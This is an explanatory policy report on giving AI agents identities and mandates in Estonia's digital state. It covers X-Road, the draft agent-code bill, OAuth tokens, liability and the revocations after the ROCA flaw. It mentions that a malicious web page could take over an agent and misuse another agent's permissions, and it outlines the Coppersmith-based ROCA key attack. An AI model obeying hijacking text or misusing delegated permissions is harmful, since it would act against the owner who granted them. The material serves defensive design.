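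Bharti Airtel, a mobile operator, used the process to verify people who needed a SIM card. Firstpost's *UIDAI suspends eKYC licence of Bharti Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank* reports that it then allegedly used the same check to open accounts for them at its sister company, Airtel Payments Bank, without their informed consent. State subsidies for cooking gas began to arrive in these accounts. The Wire put the totals at more than 2.3 million customers and as much as 470 million rupees. Privacy International's *Large telco secretly opens bank accounts using Aadhaar-linked eKYC* gives slightly lower figures.

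The Reserve Bank of India sent inspectors in November 2017, after customers complained and the press reported the practice. In December UIDAI suspended the eKYC licence keys of Airtel and Airtel Payments Bank, citing a "blatant disregard" of the Aadhaar Act, according to BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Suspends Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank’s eKYC Licence* (2017). On 7 March 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (2018) fined the payments bank 50 million rupees, about 22 rupees for each of the 2.3 million customers, for breaking its customer identification rules and its guidelines for payments banks.

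Every technical check had worked. The licence was genuine, and so was the customer, who had agreed to a check for a SIM card. UIDAI could not automatically detect what else Airtel did with the result, so the abuse came to light through complaints. An X-Road access list has the same limitation. The suspension was quick, and it hurt the companies because they needed the key for their ordinary business. A regulator can make this threat against a company like Airtel because there are few such companies and each has a lot to lose.

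### Should an agent connect directly?

Marta's company could in principle apply to join X-tee, since legal persons may subscribe, and her agent could then query registers without going through anyone's website. One advantage is that the rule of no access by default and the fixed queries would restrain an agent as firmly as any other program, because it could not get past the access list by persuasion. The cost need not be prohibitive, because X-Road can partly automate certificate handling and one security server can host several organisations, so Marta would not need her own server.

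Supervision is the first difficulty. If one in ten of the 44,000 companies founded by e-residents connected an agent, X-tee would gain 4,400 members, about four times its current membership. When X-tee had several hundred members, RIA could not find the paperwork for all of them, and data owners did not inspect the private members.

The deeper problem is that the layer relies on the requesting organisation to check its own users. When the tax board requests a record, it has already established that the person behind the request is Marta. When her company requests one, the company is both the organisation and the user, so in practice the agent would be checking itself. The access list doesn't solve this, because it controls which subsystem may call a service but not whose records the subsystem may fetch. That hardly matters for public information such as the members of a company's board. For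 tax or health records, the service's owner would have to add its own check to every service it opened to agents, and X-tee has 3,785 services.

There are two ways to keep the number of members small.

| Route | Who asks the register | Who checks that the agent may have the record | Whom the state must supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Marta's company | The owner of the register | Every company with an agent |
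| Accredited intermediary | The intermediary | The intermediary, unless the owner checks too | The intermediaries |
| Public portal | The tax board | The tax board | Its own services |

A simple form of intermediary already exists. X-tee members may pass data services on to outsiders who find a security server too expensive or too complicated, if their agreement with the data owner allows it. In 2020, about 52,000 businesses and institutions used X-tee indirectly, while 725 were members. A bookkeeping firm whose agents serve hundreds of clients could act as this kind of intermediary.

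Given what the auditors found, a signed declaration would not be enough for accreditation. The state would need the legal right to inspect an intermediary, and the intermediary would have to name the client and the agent in every request, so that the register does not record only the firm's name. The Airtel case is also a reason not to let the firm alone hold the proof of consent. RIA runs a central consent service that private members already query. If clients recorded their permission and its purpose there, an intermediary could not treat a client's consent to a VAT return as consent to a loan offer.

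An agent that uses a portal never connects to X-tee. It deals with the tax board, which makes its own requests under access rights it already holds. This also supplies the reason for each request, which the exchange layer leaves out. The tax board looks up Marta's board seat because a return for her company has arrived. Amorelli's tool in effect took this route when it gave up on X-Road and used the tax board's login, though it had the owner's full access.

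A portal has to check each request properly, and the photo theft was a failure to do so. In the same month, RIA closed the part of the state portal where company representatives manage their employees' access rights. RIA's *Data on more than 300,000 people were available on the state portal* (2021) explains that the representatives could see the names, personal codes and workplaces of 336,733 people. The function was about ten years old, and an attentive user had pointed out the problem. People used it only about 120 times a month, probably mostly to change one employee's rights. An agent doing the same task may read and store everything a page returns, so a portal open to agents should send only the fields the task needs.

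For Marta, the portal is the better choice. Her agent has one monthly task, the tax board can get the records it needs, and she has nobody to run a security server. An intermediary makes more sense for a firm that does the same work for many clients and can afford an inspection. Direct connection should remain limited to organisations that can control their own users, as most of today's members can.

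Agents would make an alarm like the one in July 2021 harder to interpret. If 50,000 people had their agents fetch their documents every night, the traffic would look much like the theft. A portal could tell the two apart more easily if agents identified themselves, as Estonia's planned agent code would let them do, and if each operator could serve only a limited number of people. An operator that suddenly requested 286,438 people's photos would then stand out within minutes.

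## Acting for another person: mandates and Estonia's agent code

Even if an agent identifies itself to the tax board, the board still needs to know whether Marta allowed it to file. Estonia solved this problem for people long ago, because accountants, employees and parents often deal with the state for somebody else.

### How an accountant files for a client

An Estonian accountant logs in to the tax board under her own identity and uses rights that the client company has given her, as Ilves explains in an account of the country's identity system. She doesn't need the client's ID card. The tax board can tell that she is not the owner, what the owner allows her to do and when her authority ends. It can't tell any of this when an AI agent does the same work through the owner's login.

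A mandate records the accountant's rights in a machine-readable statement of who may act for whom. Ilves describes it as a relation between two identifiers, the grantor's and the recipient's. The mandate adds a scope, which lists the permitted actions and limits, and an end date. In many cases the grantor also signs it digitally.

Marta can name her accountant in a mandate by entering the accountant's public personal code, because the accountant must still log in with their own key to use it. A mandate therefore needs both an identifier for whoever it names and a credential to prove that whoever logs in is the one named. Every Estonian accountant has both, and most of the dispute over the agent code is about whether an agent would.

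A mandate's scope can be narrow. Ilves found at least 191 separate permissions for tax and customs reporting alone. Company bank accounts divide permissions in the same way, with one user who can only view the account, another who can prepare payments, and a board member who must approve any payment above a threshold.

Some people may act for others without a mandate of this kind. A parent can see a child's prescriptions because of the family relationship, and Marta can file for her company because the business register lists her on its board. An agent has no such legal standing, so all its authority would have to be granted to it.

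Estonia also has a shared service, Pääsuke, where companies manage who may represent them and connected government services check those rights. A shared service would matter even more for agents, because without one every authority would build its own list and Marta would have to describe the same agent to each.

### Marta's mandate, written out

Suppose Marta could give her agent a mandate for the company's VAT returns for 2027. She would issue it to the agent code that Estonia plans to introduce.

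| Field | Marta's mandate |
|---|---|
| Who grants it | Her company, under its register code, with Marta's signature as the only board member |
| Who receives it | The agent code linked to Marta |
| Information the agent may read | The company's earlier VAT returns |
| Action it may take | Submit one VAT return for each month of 2027 |
| Amount | Between €700 and €1,200 to pay |
| What needs Marta's signature | Any other amount, any refund, any correction to an earlier return |
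| Passing the mandate on | Not allowed |
| Valid | 1 February 2027 to 20 January 2028 |

The amounts come from the company's books. It charges €1,200 of VAT in a normal month, so that is the most it would owe for one. The lower limit allows for €500 of VAT on purchases, which corresponds to purchases of about €2,080. The usual return of €960 would go through, but one for €9,600 would not. A good month with €7,000 of sales would also wait for Marta, because the company would owe about €1,440. A mandate that ended with the calendar year would not cover December's return, which is due on 20 January.

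These limits cap the damage but do not ensure that the return is correct. If the company owes €960, the agent could still declare €700, and Marta would not hear about it. Twelve such mistakes would leave €3,120 of tax unpaid. Giving the agent Marta's full login would be riskier, because it could then declare any figure and reschedule the company's tax debts.

A mandate for a human accountant rarely needs so much detail. She would phone Marta before filing a return ten times the usual size, but an agent might not stop to ask. The table limits the number of returns because an agent may run as several copies, and it forbids passing the mandate on because some agents hand parts of their work to other agents.

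The mandate is also limited to the tax board, so paying the €960 requires a second one at the bank. In its June announcement, the Estonian Government gave examples of limits on an agent, such as only viewing data, only preparing a document, only drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit. Marta could let the agent draw up the payment for her to approve, or let it pay only the tax board, up to €1,200 a month.

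Few owners will choose carefully from 191 permissions. Some will tick everything to make the agent work, and others will ask the agent which boxes to tick. A ready-made package of permissions called "monthly VAT return" would help, and the tax board could suggest the amounts based on the company's last twelve returns.

Granting the mandate should always require a signature. Ilves writes that the grantor signs in many cases, which suggests a login is sometimes enough. If a login were enough to grant a mandate to an agent, an agent already working in Marta's session could give its own code every permission on the list.

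### From "AI ID codes" to a bill

The agent code came out of Eesti.ai, an advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal set up. At its second meeting, on 17 June 2026, the board agreed that Estonia should create digital identities for AI agents, or "AI ID codes", and Michal backed the proposal. The codes were meant for agents of people, companies and organisations. The government gave no start date. Michal said it must be clear who acts for whom and who is ultimately responsible, but the announcement did not specify who would be responsible.

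Foreign coverage went well beyond this. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) used the present tense for what was still a plan. ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia aims to be first to give AI agents official digital IDs* described a state-recognised identity for the agents themselves. Biometric Update's *Estonia’s AI agent ID plan raises new questions about digital identity* concluded that an agent is now an identity in Estonia. Bloomberg's headline, which Ilves quotes, described Estonia as granting legal rights to bots.

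Ilves complained in August that nearly all of this coverage missed that the plan was a modest extension of existing systems. His complaint is fair about legal rights, which nobody had proposed, but less so about identity, since the government itself had promised "digital identities for AI agents" in a headline.

Ilves is also an advocate. According to the Ukrainian news article *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"*, he co-founded Agentic State, an initiative launched in 2025 to study how agents could change public administration, and he believes the main risk for governments is doing nothing.

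Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, who had run e-Residency before joining the government, was responsible for the bill. In September, Vahtras (2026) argued in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* for a registration framework to close an "accountability gap". Her ministry's draft followed in October, and the other parts of government had 12 days to comment. *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), in Estonia's Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости, reported that practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised the draft while the other ministries had said nothing.

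The draft was much narrower than the June plan. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the government first planned to let both people and companies register agents, with several per person. Under the draft, only individuals can register agents at first, one each. The government will assess how the system works before going further.

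Marta's company could not register an agent in this first stage. Marta might register one as an individual, if the register accepts e-residents, but the agent would be linked to her and not to the company whose VAT it files. The company could perhaps grant a mandate to Marta's personal agent code, as in the table above, but only if the tax board accepted mandates from a company to a private person's software. An accounting firm would have a bigger problem, because it could not register a code either and its work for hundreds of clients would have to run under its employees' private codes.

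A trial that starts with individuals and leaves out companies will also produce little evidence about the repetitive work that people most want to hand to agents. Most people in Estonia file an income tax return once a year, and the tax board pre-fills much of it, whereas companies file every month.

No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The cabinet approved the bill anyway on 12 November, less than three weeks after ERR reported the objections. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that the bill's stated aim is to make clear whether a person or that person's agent performed an action, and to ensure that agents' actions are safe, controlled and linked to a specific human. Supporters called the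 plan a bold step, while critics called it a PR stunt.

The bill amends the Public Information Act, as Teige notes. That law governs state databases, while other laws cover ID cards and electronic signatures. The choice suggests that the government is creating a new register entry rather than a new kind of credential. The cabinet has approved the bill, but the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, must pass it before it can take effect.

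### One identity for many agents

In the design Ilves describes, a person would request a linked machine identity with its own code. The code would have the same format as a personal code but come from a visibly different series, with the working assumption that it would begin with 9. The state would keep these codes in a separate register and link each one to its owner.

In today's personal codes, the first digit shows the holder's sex and century of birth. The digits 1 to 8 cover everyone born between 1800 and 2199, so 9 is available. Agent codes in the same format would fit the eleven-digit column that Estonian databases already have, and a mandate could hold an agent code wherever it now holds a personal one. But a system that hasn't been updated may treat the agent as a person or try to work out its date of birth.

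The code would stand for what Ilves calls a digital twin of the person, rather than for a particular agent, and one or many agents could then be linked to it. Ilves credits the argument for this to Taavi Kotka, who helped start e-Residency. Kotka argues that someone might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on any given day, so that person needs one separate digital identity to entrust to all of them, whatever the software and however often it changes.

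The alternative, one code per agent, would soon create too much paperwork to manage. Someone with a dozen agents, each updated weekly, would have to make more than 600 registrations a year. The register would also have to decide whether each copy of a program counts as a separate agent. The October draft's limit of one registration per person therefore seems less of a cut than it first appears, provided that the one registration may cover several agents.

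But a single code also has drawbacks. Suppose Marta uses one agent for VAT and another to find cheap flights, and both act under her code. If her mandates attach only to the code, the flight agent is also allowed to file VAT returns. A malicious web page that took control of the flight agent could then use a permission Marta meant for the VAT agent.

Estonia already has a remedy for this. Marta has one personal code but can hold several credentials, each with its own keys. In the same way, one agent code could have a separate key for each agent, and each mandate could name the key that may use it. The state would still register only one identity per person, and the flight agent's key would not give it access to the tax board.

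A second drawback affects the state more than Marta. If a popular bookkeeping agent has a bug, the tax board will want to find every return prepared with it, but a code that identifies only the owner doesn't show which software was used. Filings could include the software's name and version in a separate field. The tax board would have no proof that the field was accurate, but most owners would have no reason to lie, and an approximate list would be much more useful than none.

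If a mandate limits the number of actions, it works however many copies of the agent are running. Suppose Marta's agent runs on both her laptop and a rented server, and on 18 March both copies prepare February's return. With a limit of one return per month, the tax board accepts the first and holds the second, even if the two are identical. The bank needs the same limit on payments. Otherwise each copy could pay €960, and the company would have to recover the extra payment or wait for it to be used against the next month's tax.

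### What Cybernetica objected to

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital state and still maintains parts of it. It sent the ministry 11 pages of comments, according to Daily Baltic. Cybernetica found the draft incomplete, contradictory and badly prepared, warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous, and advised the ministries not to approve it.

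Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. To be secure, he said, it would need its own means of logging in and signing, about as strong as the ones people use. If its security were weaker and people gave it broad authority, it could lower the security of the whole system.

Marta's agent illustrates Ansper's argument. To steal from her company today, a criminal has to get hold of her card and PIN or trick her into using them. If the tax board also let her agent log in with a password stored in a file on her laptop, a criminal who copied that file could submit returns as her agent from anywhere, and the card's stronger security would no longer protect her.

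Strong authentication is also harder to provide for a program than for a person. The two higher EU assurance levels require two kinds of factor, such as a card and a PIN. A program can keep a key in a tamper-resistant chip, but any password it uses is usually stored on the same computer, so whoever controls that computer controls both. Software has no face or fingerprints that could serve as a third kind. An agent's key can probably be made as hard to copy as a card, but the agent has no equivalent of the PIN unless a person takes part.

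An agent cannot legally be a signatory. An electronic seal would suit it, but only companies and other legal persons can use one. Companies could not register agents, however, and the people who could would have no legal instrument for letting their agents sign.

Ansper's warning depends on two conditions, weak security and broad authority, and the government could address either. A criminal who stole the key to an agent with Marta's mandate could file only one return a month, for between €700 and €1,200. That risk hardly justifies a passport-grade credential. Estonia could let weakly protected agents read or draft, and require a hardware key or a person's confirmation for anything that moves money or binds the owner. It would then need the detailed mandates from the first day.

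Vahtras replied that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, not give AI agents their own identities. This position is coherent, and more modest than the one the government took in June. A code that only labels a filing needs much less security than one that grants access. If the agent code only marks a filing that Marta's own login has already authenticated, it gives criminals no new way to gain access.

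But a label that nobody verifies works only for honest users, because a criminal who had taken over Marta's session would leave it off. The label would still be useful, since honest owners' agents will probably make up most of the automated traffic, and the tax board could use it to study their mistakes or show them simpler pages. But it would not make the agents' actions safe and controlled, which is part of the bill's stated aim. Estonia's data protection regulator has raised a similar point, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*, and questions what an entry in the register could prove. An entry proves at most that a person registered a code, not that a given program was entitled to use it or that the owner wanted a particular return filed.

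One design would partly satisfy both sides. Marta could log in with Smart-ID and choose to open the session for her agent instead of for herself. The tax board would then mark the session with her agent code and restrict it to the agent's mandate. Authentication would be as strong as it is now, the label would be accurate as long as owners chose the right option, and the agent could not access the rest of her account. Scanning a code once a month would be little work for Marta, but the design would suit an owner much less if the agent had to work every night.

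Estonia had a similar problem with e-Residency. The state found it easier to open a register than to set up the checks it needed, as the delayed check on Finnish business bans showed. Vahtras knows that history better than most ministers would.

### Building the receiving side

The Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) is working on those checks in a project called Reason Reserve, or Aruait in Estonian. It runs from May 2026 to April 2028 with €1 million from the Government Office's innovation fund, part of which is EU money. RIA distinguishes the project from Eesti.ai's identity initiative, which deals with how a person or business grants authority to an agent. Aruait focuses on how a public institution verifies that authority, allows suitable actions and keeps responsibility clear.

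The project will define how a service can establish whom an agent represents and what it is allowed to do. It will identify what information services need about agents and the organisations responsible for them, and assess which technical standards fit. It will then test one complete service process, including the points where a person has to step in. RIA has not settled the architecture, and as of late October it had not set a date for consulting the market.

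Its most useful idea so far is the division between access, action and signature. For Marta's agent, it would work like this.

| Permission | What the service has to decide | In Marta's case |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the agent may retrieve, for whom and for what purpose | Earlier VAT returns, but no letters from the tax board and no customs records |
| Action | Which submissions or changes it may make | One VAT return a month within the limits |
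| Approval or signature | When a person must review, confirm or sign | Refunds, corrections and unusual amounts |

RIA states that permission to retrieve information should not automatically include permission to act, and that authority to carry out a task does not settle whether somebody must sign. The reverse of the first rule, that permission to act should not automatically include permission to retrieve information, would also be worth adopting. An agent that works from the company's own books can submit a return without reading anything at the tax board. Many agents send what they read to a model on another company's servers, so an agent that can submit but not browse shares less data with outsiders.

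Kratt Nation, a paper by an Estonian working group, also argues that an agent's limits belong in the receiving system, according to ComplexDiscovery. The kratt is a servant in Estonian folklore, made from household objects, and Estonians use the name for AI.

The argument is persuasive because the other places to enforce a limit are weak. Marta can instruct her agent never to file for more than €1,200, but agents sometimes misread instructions, and text in a document can mislead them. The company that makes the agent can build in a limit, but the tax board cannot inspect it. If the tax board's own system refuses a return for €9,600, the limit holds regardless of what the agent was told or how it reasoned. The drawback is the work involved, since every authority would have to read and apply mandates, and many run old systems.

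The timetable may also cause trouble. If parliament passes the bill quickly, people could have agent codes a year or more before RIA finishes working out what government services should do with them, and few services would read the codes in the meantime.

### Wallets and access tokens

Other places besides Estonia are working on this problem, and some of the technology already exists. Two alternatives matter most for a case like Marta's.

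The EU's digital identity wallet is a phone app that stores verified documents and lets the holder show a service only the facts it needs, such as being over 18. EU law requires every member state to offer one by the end of 2026. Ilves contrasts the wallet, which issues credentials that people present to prove something, with Estonia's personal code, which works as an address that all registers share. The wallet is good for proving who Marta is, but it is a poor fit for an agent working on its own because the law puts the sharing of data under the user's "sole control", the same phrase that causes difficulty when an agent uses a signing key.

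Delegated access tokens are much closer to what an agent needs. Apps use them when a person gives permission to read a calendar, for example. The most common standard, OAuth 2.0, dates from 2012. For Marta's agent, it would work roughly like this.

1. The agent's software sends Marta's browser to the tax board with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Marta logs in at the tax board and approves or rejects the list. The agent never sees her login.
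3. The tax board gives the software a token, a piece of data that stands for those permissions and expires after a set time.
4. The software attaches the token to each request, and the tax board refuses anything the token does not cover.

With such a token, Amorelli's tool would not have needed the owner's whole session. Later additions to the standard suit agents even better. A 2020 addition lets a token identify both the person concerned and the party acting for that person, so a service can tell delegation from impersonation. A 2023 addition lets a token include details such as an amount and a recipient, enough to express most of Marta's mandate.

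Anyone who copies the simplest kind of token can use it until it expires. A token also normally works only with the service that issued it or that service's partners, so a permission Marta gives at the tax board is not valid at the business register.

| | What the tax board could learn | What would limit the agent | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code with mandates | That an agent is acting, and for whom | A mandate that any authority can look up | Bill approved by the cabinet, individuals first |
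| EU identity wallet | Verified facts about Marta | Her approval each time the wallet shares data | Member states must offer one by the end of the year |
| Access token | Which software is acting, for whom and with what permissions | The token's list of permissions and its expiry | In everyday use on commercial websites |

Estonia could use both mandates and tokens. The tax board could look up Marta's mandate in a shared register, then issue a half-hour token that covers only what the mandate allows. The mandate would record her decision in one place for every authority, and her agent would use short-lived tokens for daily transactions. Countries with no common personal code could easily copy the tokens but would find the shared register much harder to copy.

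NIST, the American standards institute, has started with access tokens. Its cybersecurity centre's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposes a project to show how existing standards such as OAuth could apply to agents. The paper concentrates on agents that organisations run within their own systems, where the same organisation controls both the agent and the service. A tax board has the harder task of dealing with agents that strangers have set up on their own computers. Even so, if American software companies build their agents around NIST's choices, a small country will probably have to accept the same formats, however good its own register is.

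### Who is liable

Under ordinary rules on representation, a representative's act binds the person represented if it is within the representative's authority. An act outside that authority generally does not bind them unless they later approve it. A human who exceeds a mandate may have to compensate the other party. An AI agent has no money and is not a legal person, so a claim against it would be worthless and someone else has to bear the loss.

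If Marta's agent files a wrong return within its mandate, the company owes the correct tax, just as it would if a human bookkeeper had made the mistake. This follows the principle in the EU's rules on assurance levels that the person who delegates remains accountable. The company could claim its losses from a careless accountant, who may well be insured, but it will usually have no claim if the agent is a free tool from the internet.

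EU product law will not fill that gap. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates natural persons for harm such as injury or damaged property, so it would not cover a company's tax bill. It also exempts free open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. A business that wants to share the risk will have to buy its agent from a firm that accepts liability in the contract.

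Suppose instead that the agent exceeds its mandate by filing a return for €9,600 when the register limits it to €1,200, and the tax board accepts the return. The company can reasonably argue that the tax board could see the limit and ignored it. If Marta had written the limit only in the agent's instructions, the tax board could not have known about it, and the company would have a much weaker case. A limit in a shared register therefore protects the owner legally as well as practically.

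This gives government services a reason to prefer broad mandates, because they can be blamed for each limit they miss. A bill that only creates a register will not overcome that preference. It would help if the law barred a service from holding the owner to a filing it accepted outside the registered mandate.

Owners also need a reason to label filings made by their agents. If they are fully liable either way, a label can only attract attention. The tax board might waive the penalty, but still collect the tax, for a first honest mistake in a labelled filing that was within the agent's mandate. An owner might then blame a deliberately false return on the agent, so the waiver should not cover refunds or repeated errors.

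Liability is also the best argument for starting with individuals. Linking each agent code to a person gives investigators someone to hold responsible, even after a shell company has disappeared. When the government admits companies, it could keep this advantage by requiring each company's agent code to name a responsible person too. For Marta's company, that would be Marta.

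## Suspending and revoking access

If each agent is linked to a responsible person, the state knows who should answer for a mistake, but the agent can still repeat it. Marta needs a way to cut off her agent, and so does the tax board in case she can't or won't. Estonia has experience withdrawing digital identities, both from individual fraudsters and, once, from more than half its population.

A state can suspend a credential temporarily or revoke it permanently. On an Estonian card, either measure invalidates the certificates, but the chip can still produce signatures. A certificate is a signed file, and copies of it don't change when the state suspends or revokes it, so every service that accepts the card has to check whether the certificate is still valid.

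### How a service finds out

| Method | How it works | How long a withdrawn credential keeps working | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | The issuer regularly publishes a signed list of withdrawn certificates, and services download it | Until the next list, so up to 12 hours if the issuer publishes twice a day | A service keeps using an old list |
| Live status query | The service sends the issuer a question about one certificate and gets a signed answer | Seconds, or longer if the service reuses earlier answers | The issuer's server fails, and the service must admit everyone or nobody |
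| Short lifetime | The credential expires soon after issue and the holder has to get a new one | At most one lifetime, for example 30 minutes | The issuer goes on renewing it, or the renewal system fails and locks everyone out |

X-tee, the data exchange layer, uses a variant of the live query. Each request includes a recent answer about whether the sender's certificate is still valid, so the receiving server doesn't have to contact the issuer. The delay in detecting a revocation is the age of that answer.

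When a status query fails, a service has to either turn everybody away or admit everybody. Turning everybody away may leave patients without prescriptions because a server broke down, while admitting everybody lets a thief use a stolen card during an outage, including one the thief caused. The choice is easier with agents, since they can retry an hour later with little trouble. A tax board could refuse agents whenever it can't confirm their status and still be more lenient with people.

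None of these methods ends an open session, because the certificate is checked only at login. If Marta revoked hers while an agent was working in her session, the agent could keep working until the session expired. To cut off access sooner, a service has to check the certificate again before each important action or close the holder's sessions itself.

### The flaw in the 2017 cards

On 30 August 2017, an international team of researchers told RIA that the chip in most Estonian ID cards generated weak keys. An initial count put the number of affected cards at nearly 750,000, all issued since mid-October 2014. E-Residency opened in December 2014, so all its cards apparently had the flaw.

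The cards used RSA, a common type of key pair. To create one, the chip picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get N, which is part of the public key. On a typical card, N had 2,048 binary digits (bits) and each prime had about 1,024. Nobody knows a practical way to work out primes of that size from N if the chip picked them at random.

Finding large primes is slow work for a smart card, so Infineon, the German company that made the chip, used a shortcut. All its primes had the form

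p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first 126 prime numbers and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. M is more than 960 bits long and was the same on every card with keys of this size. Only k and a varied, and both are much smaller than p.

An attacker could guess a, then use a method devised by the mathematician Don Coppersmith to find k or rule the guess out. There are about 2^254 possible values of a, far too many to try. But Coppersmith's method needs only about half the bits of p, so the attacker can replace M with a smaller number that divides it, which leaves about 2^34 (17 billion) values. Cybernetica, which helped repair the cards, estimates that breaking one key would take an average of 140 years on a single processor and cost about $1,000 in electricity. A thousand processors would need about seven weeks.

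The researchers called the flaw ROCA, for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack". Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reports that the original cost estimates assumed rented computers, which are an expensive way to obtain many keys. That mattered in a country where people vote online.

### Sixty-five days to a suspension

| Date | What happened | Days since the warning |
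|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | Researchers warn RIA | 0 |
| 5 September | The government tells the public | 6 |
| 25 October | RIA releases a software update, and new cards get a different type of key | 56 |
| 31 October | Large-scale updating begins | 62 |
| 3 November | The police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards | 65 |
| 8 December | About 327,000 cards have been updated | 100 |
| 1 April 2018 | Deadline after which the police revoke the remaining certificates | 214 |

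At first, RIA only restricted access to a state database where anyone could look up a cardholder's public key. *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes RIA's director general, Taimar Peterkop, who called the risk theoretical and said there was no evidence that anyone had misused a digital identity. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, guessed that things were worse than the politicians admitted.

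Closing the database made a mass attack harder but could not hide the public keys, because everyone who had received a signed document from a cardholder already had that person's certificate. The lack of evidence of attacks was not very reassuring either, since an attacker who had worked out someone's private key could log in as the owner and the records would show an ordinary login.

One of several reasons the police took so long to order a suspension was legal. Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-American newspaper, reported the view that a theoretical risk was not enough to justify revoking every affected certificate, although the state would have had to act if someone had cracked a card. This rule is reasonable for one stolen card, where the harm is limited. When the flaw is in every card, the rule means the state waits until someone is harmed, and that person may never find out.

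Another reason was the damage a cutoff would do. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) analysed 32 interviews with 41 people who had handled the crisis. Revocation would have disrupted financial transactions, e-health systems, the tax board's online services and the government's document exchange. Some services accepted only the ID card.

The state also had no alternative to offer until late October. Cybernetica estimated that replacing all the cards would have taken at least a year, because the state would have needed to choose and certify a new chip, buy the cards, and hand them out at police offices with few staff.

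Responsibility was unclear too. The police, under the interior ministry, issue the cards, while RIA, then under the economy ministry, looks after the software. Because nobody had broken a card, officials did not declare an emergency or use the formal plan for cyber crises. One interviewee described an informal "this-is-not-a-crisis" protocol. It worked, largely because the people involved knew each other and were willing to work long hours. Another interviewee objected that plans and exercises had little point if officials then did something completely different.

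The deadline was 30 October, when the researchers were due to present their full findings. After that, anyone with enough computing power could try the attack. The police suspended the certificates four days later.

### What made the suspension bearable

Estonia's most important choice was to suspend the certificates rather than revoke them, because a suspended certificate can be repaired. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) notes that other countries revoked the affected certificates, while Estonians could renew theirs from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader. Suspended cards also worked as physical identity documents, according to SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*. This didn't help e-residents, whose cards have only digital uses.

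According to the University of Tartu, the remote update system existed because older certificates had an unconventional format that future versions of Chrome would have rejected. The state used the system again in 2017, before the crisis, to replace certificates that depended on an outdated hash function, and it revoked those that people had not updated by 1 July.

The repair also needed some luck. Engineers could not load better keys onto the cards, because the rules for legally binding signatures require each card to generate its own keys and never release them. But the same chip could also generate elliptic-curve keys, which the flaw did not affect. Most services could already handle these because Mobile-ID had switched to them years earlier.

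Even so, the update system could not cope with so many cards at once and had technical failures in the first days. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) describes how the police extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres. An e-resident in Brazil could hardly use those, so the remote update mattered even more abroad. Some people switched to Mobile-ID, which gained 26,000 users, for a total of 160,000.

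RIA concluded that the official channels for warnings had failed, and that Estonia heard about the flaw only because researchers got in touch. In IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*, former president Toomas Hendrik Ilves said that Infineon had known since February, but that neither it nor the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, had told Estonia. If so, the country lost more time before the warning than after it. RIA also concluded that people need an alternative to the card, since handwritten signatures were no longer a realistic substitute in most services. It said the public and the media have to be told about such risks early. Cybernetica added that the state should be able to switch to a different type of key again, perhaps one that does not exist yet.

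Estonia dealt with a smaller flaw the following year. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found that the manufacturer had sometimes generated private keys outside the chip. In several cases it had copied the same key into the cards of different people, who could then impersonate each other. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that more than 70,000 cards had keys generated outside the chip and that about 12,500 of them were still in use in 2018. Holders got two weeks to replace these cards before revocation, although RIA had known about the problem since February 2017, more than a year before the deadline was set. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing.

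### Withdrawing one e-resident's card

Estonian police can immediately suspend the certificates on an e-resident's digital ID, which ends the holder's access to all digital services. They can do this if they suspect misuse or hear that the holder no longer has the card. The Estonian Ministry of Finance's *Analysis of risks related to the e-Residency programme* names two forms of misuse, which are committing offences with the digital ID and giving it to somebody else to use. After the suspension, the police investigate and can declare the document invalid if they confirm misuse.

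Nobody has a right to e-residency, which Estonia treats as a benefit for people it considers reliable. Under Estonia's general rules on administrative decisions, a person whose card is revoked can challenge the decision with the police or in an administrative court, normally within 30 days. Because there is no right to the card, the challenge would mostly concern whether the police got the facts right and followed the procedure. The state has more freedom to revoke e-residency than to revoke the digital identity its own residents need for ordinary life, and it could claim the same freedom over agent codes.

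Finding the misuse is harder. An e-resident can use the card with businesses in any country, and the ministry concedes that a suspension depends on someone reporting the facts to the Estonian police. A foreign authority has to notice the offence, connect it with an Estonian digital ID and decide that it is worth reporting.

Cases seem to get stuck at the follow-up checks. From 2016 to the end of 2020, the police revoked the digital IDs of 90 e-residents, out of about 76,000 people the program had admitted by then. In 2024 alone, after software had taken over these checks, they revoked more than twice as many.

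Far more e-residency cards expire than the police revoke. At the start of 2026, more than half of all e-residents no longer had a valid card, mostly because they had let it expire. Expiry doesn't require anyone to detect misuse or decide to revoke a card. It cuts off honest holders as well as dishonest ones, but it also disables thousands of forgotten credentials that a thief might otherwise find.

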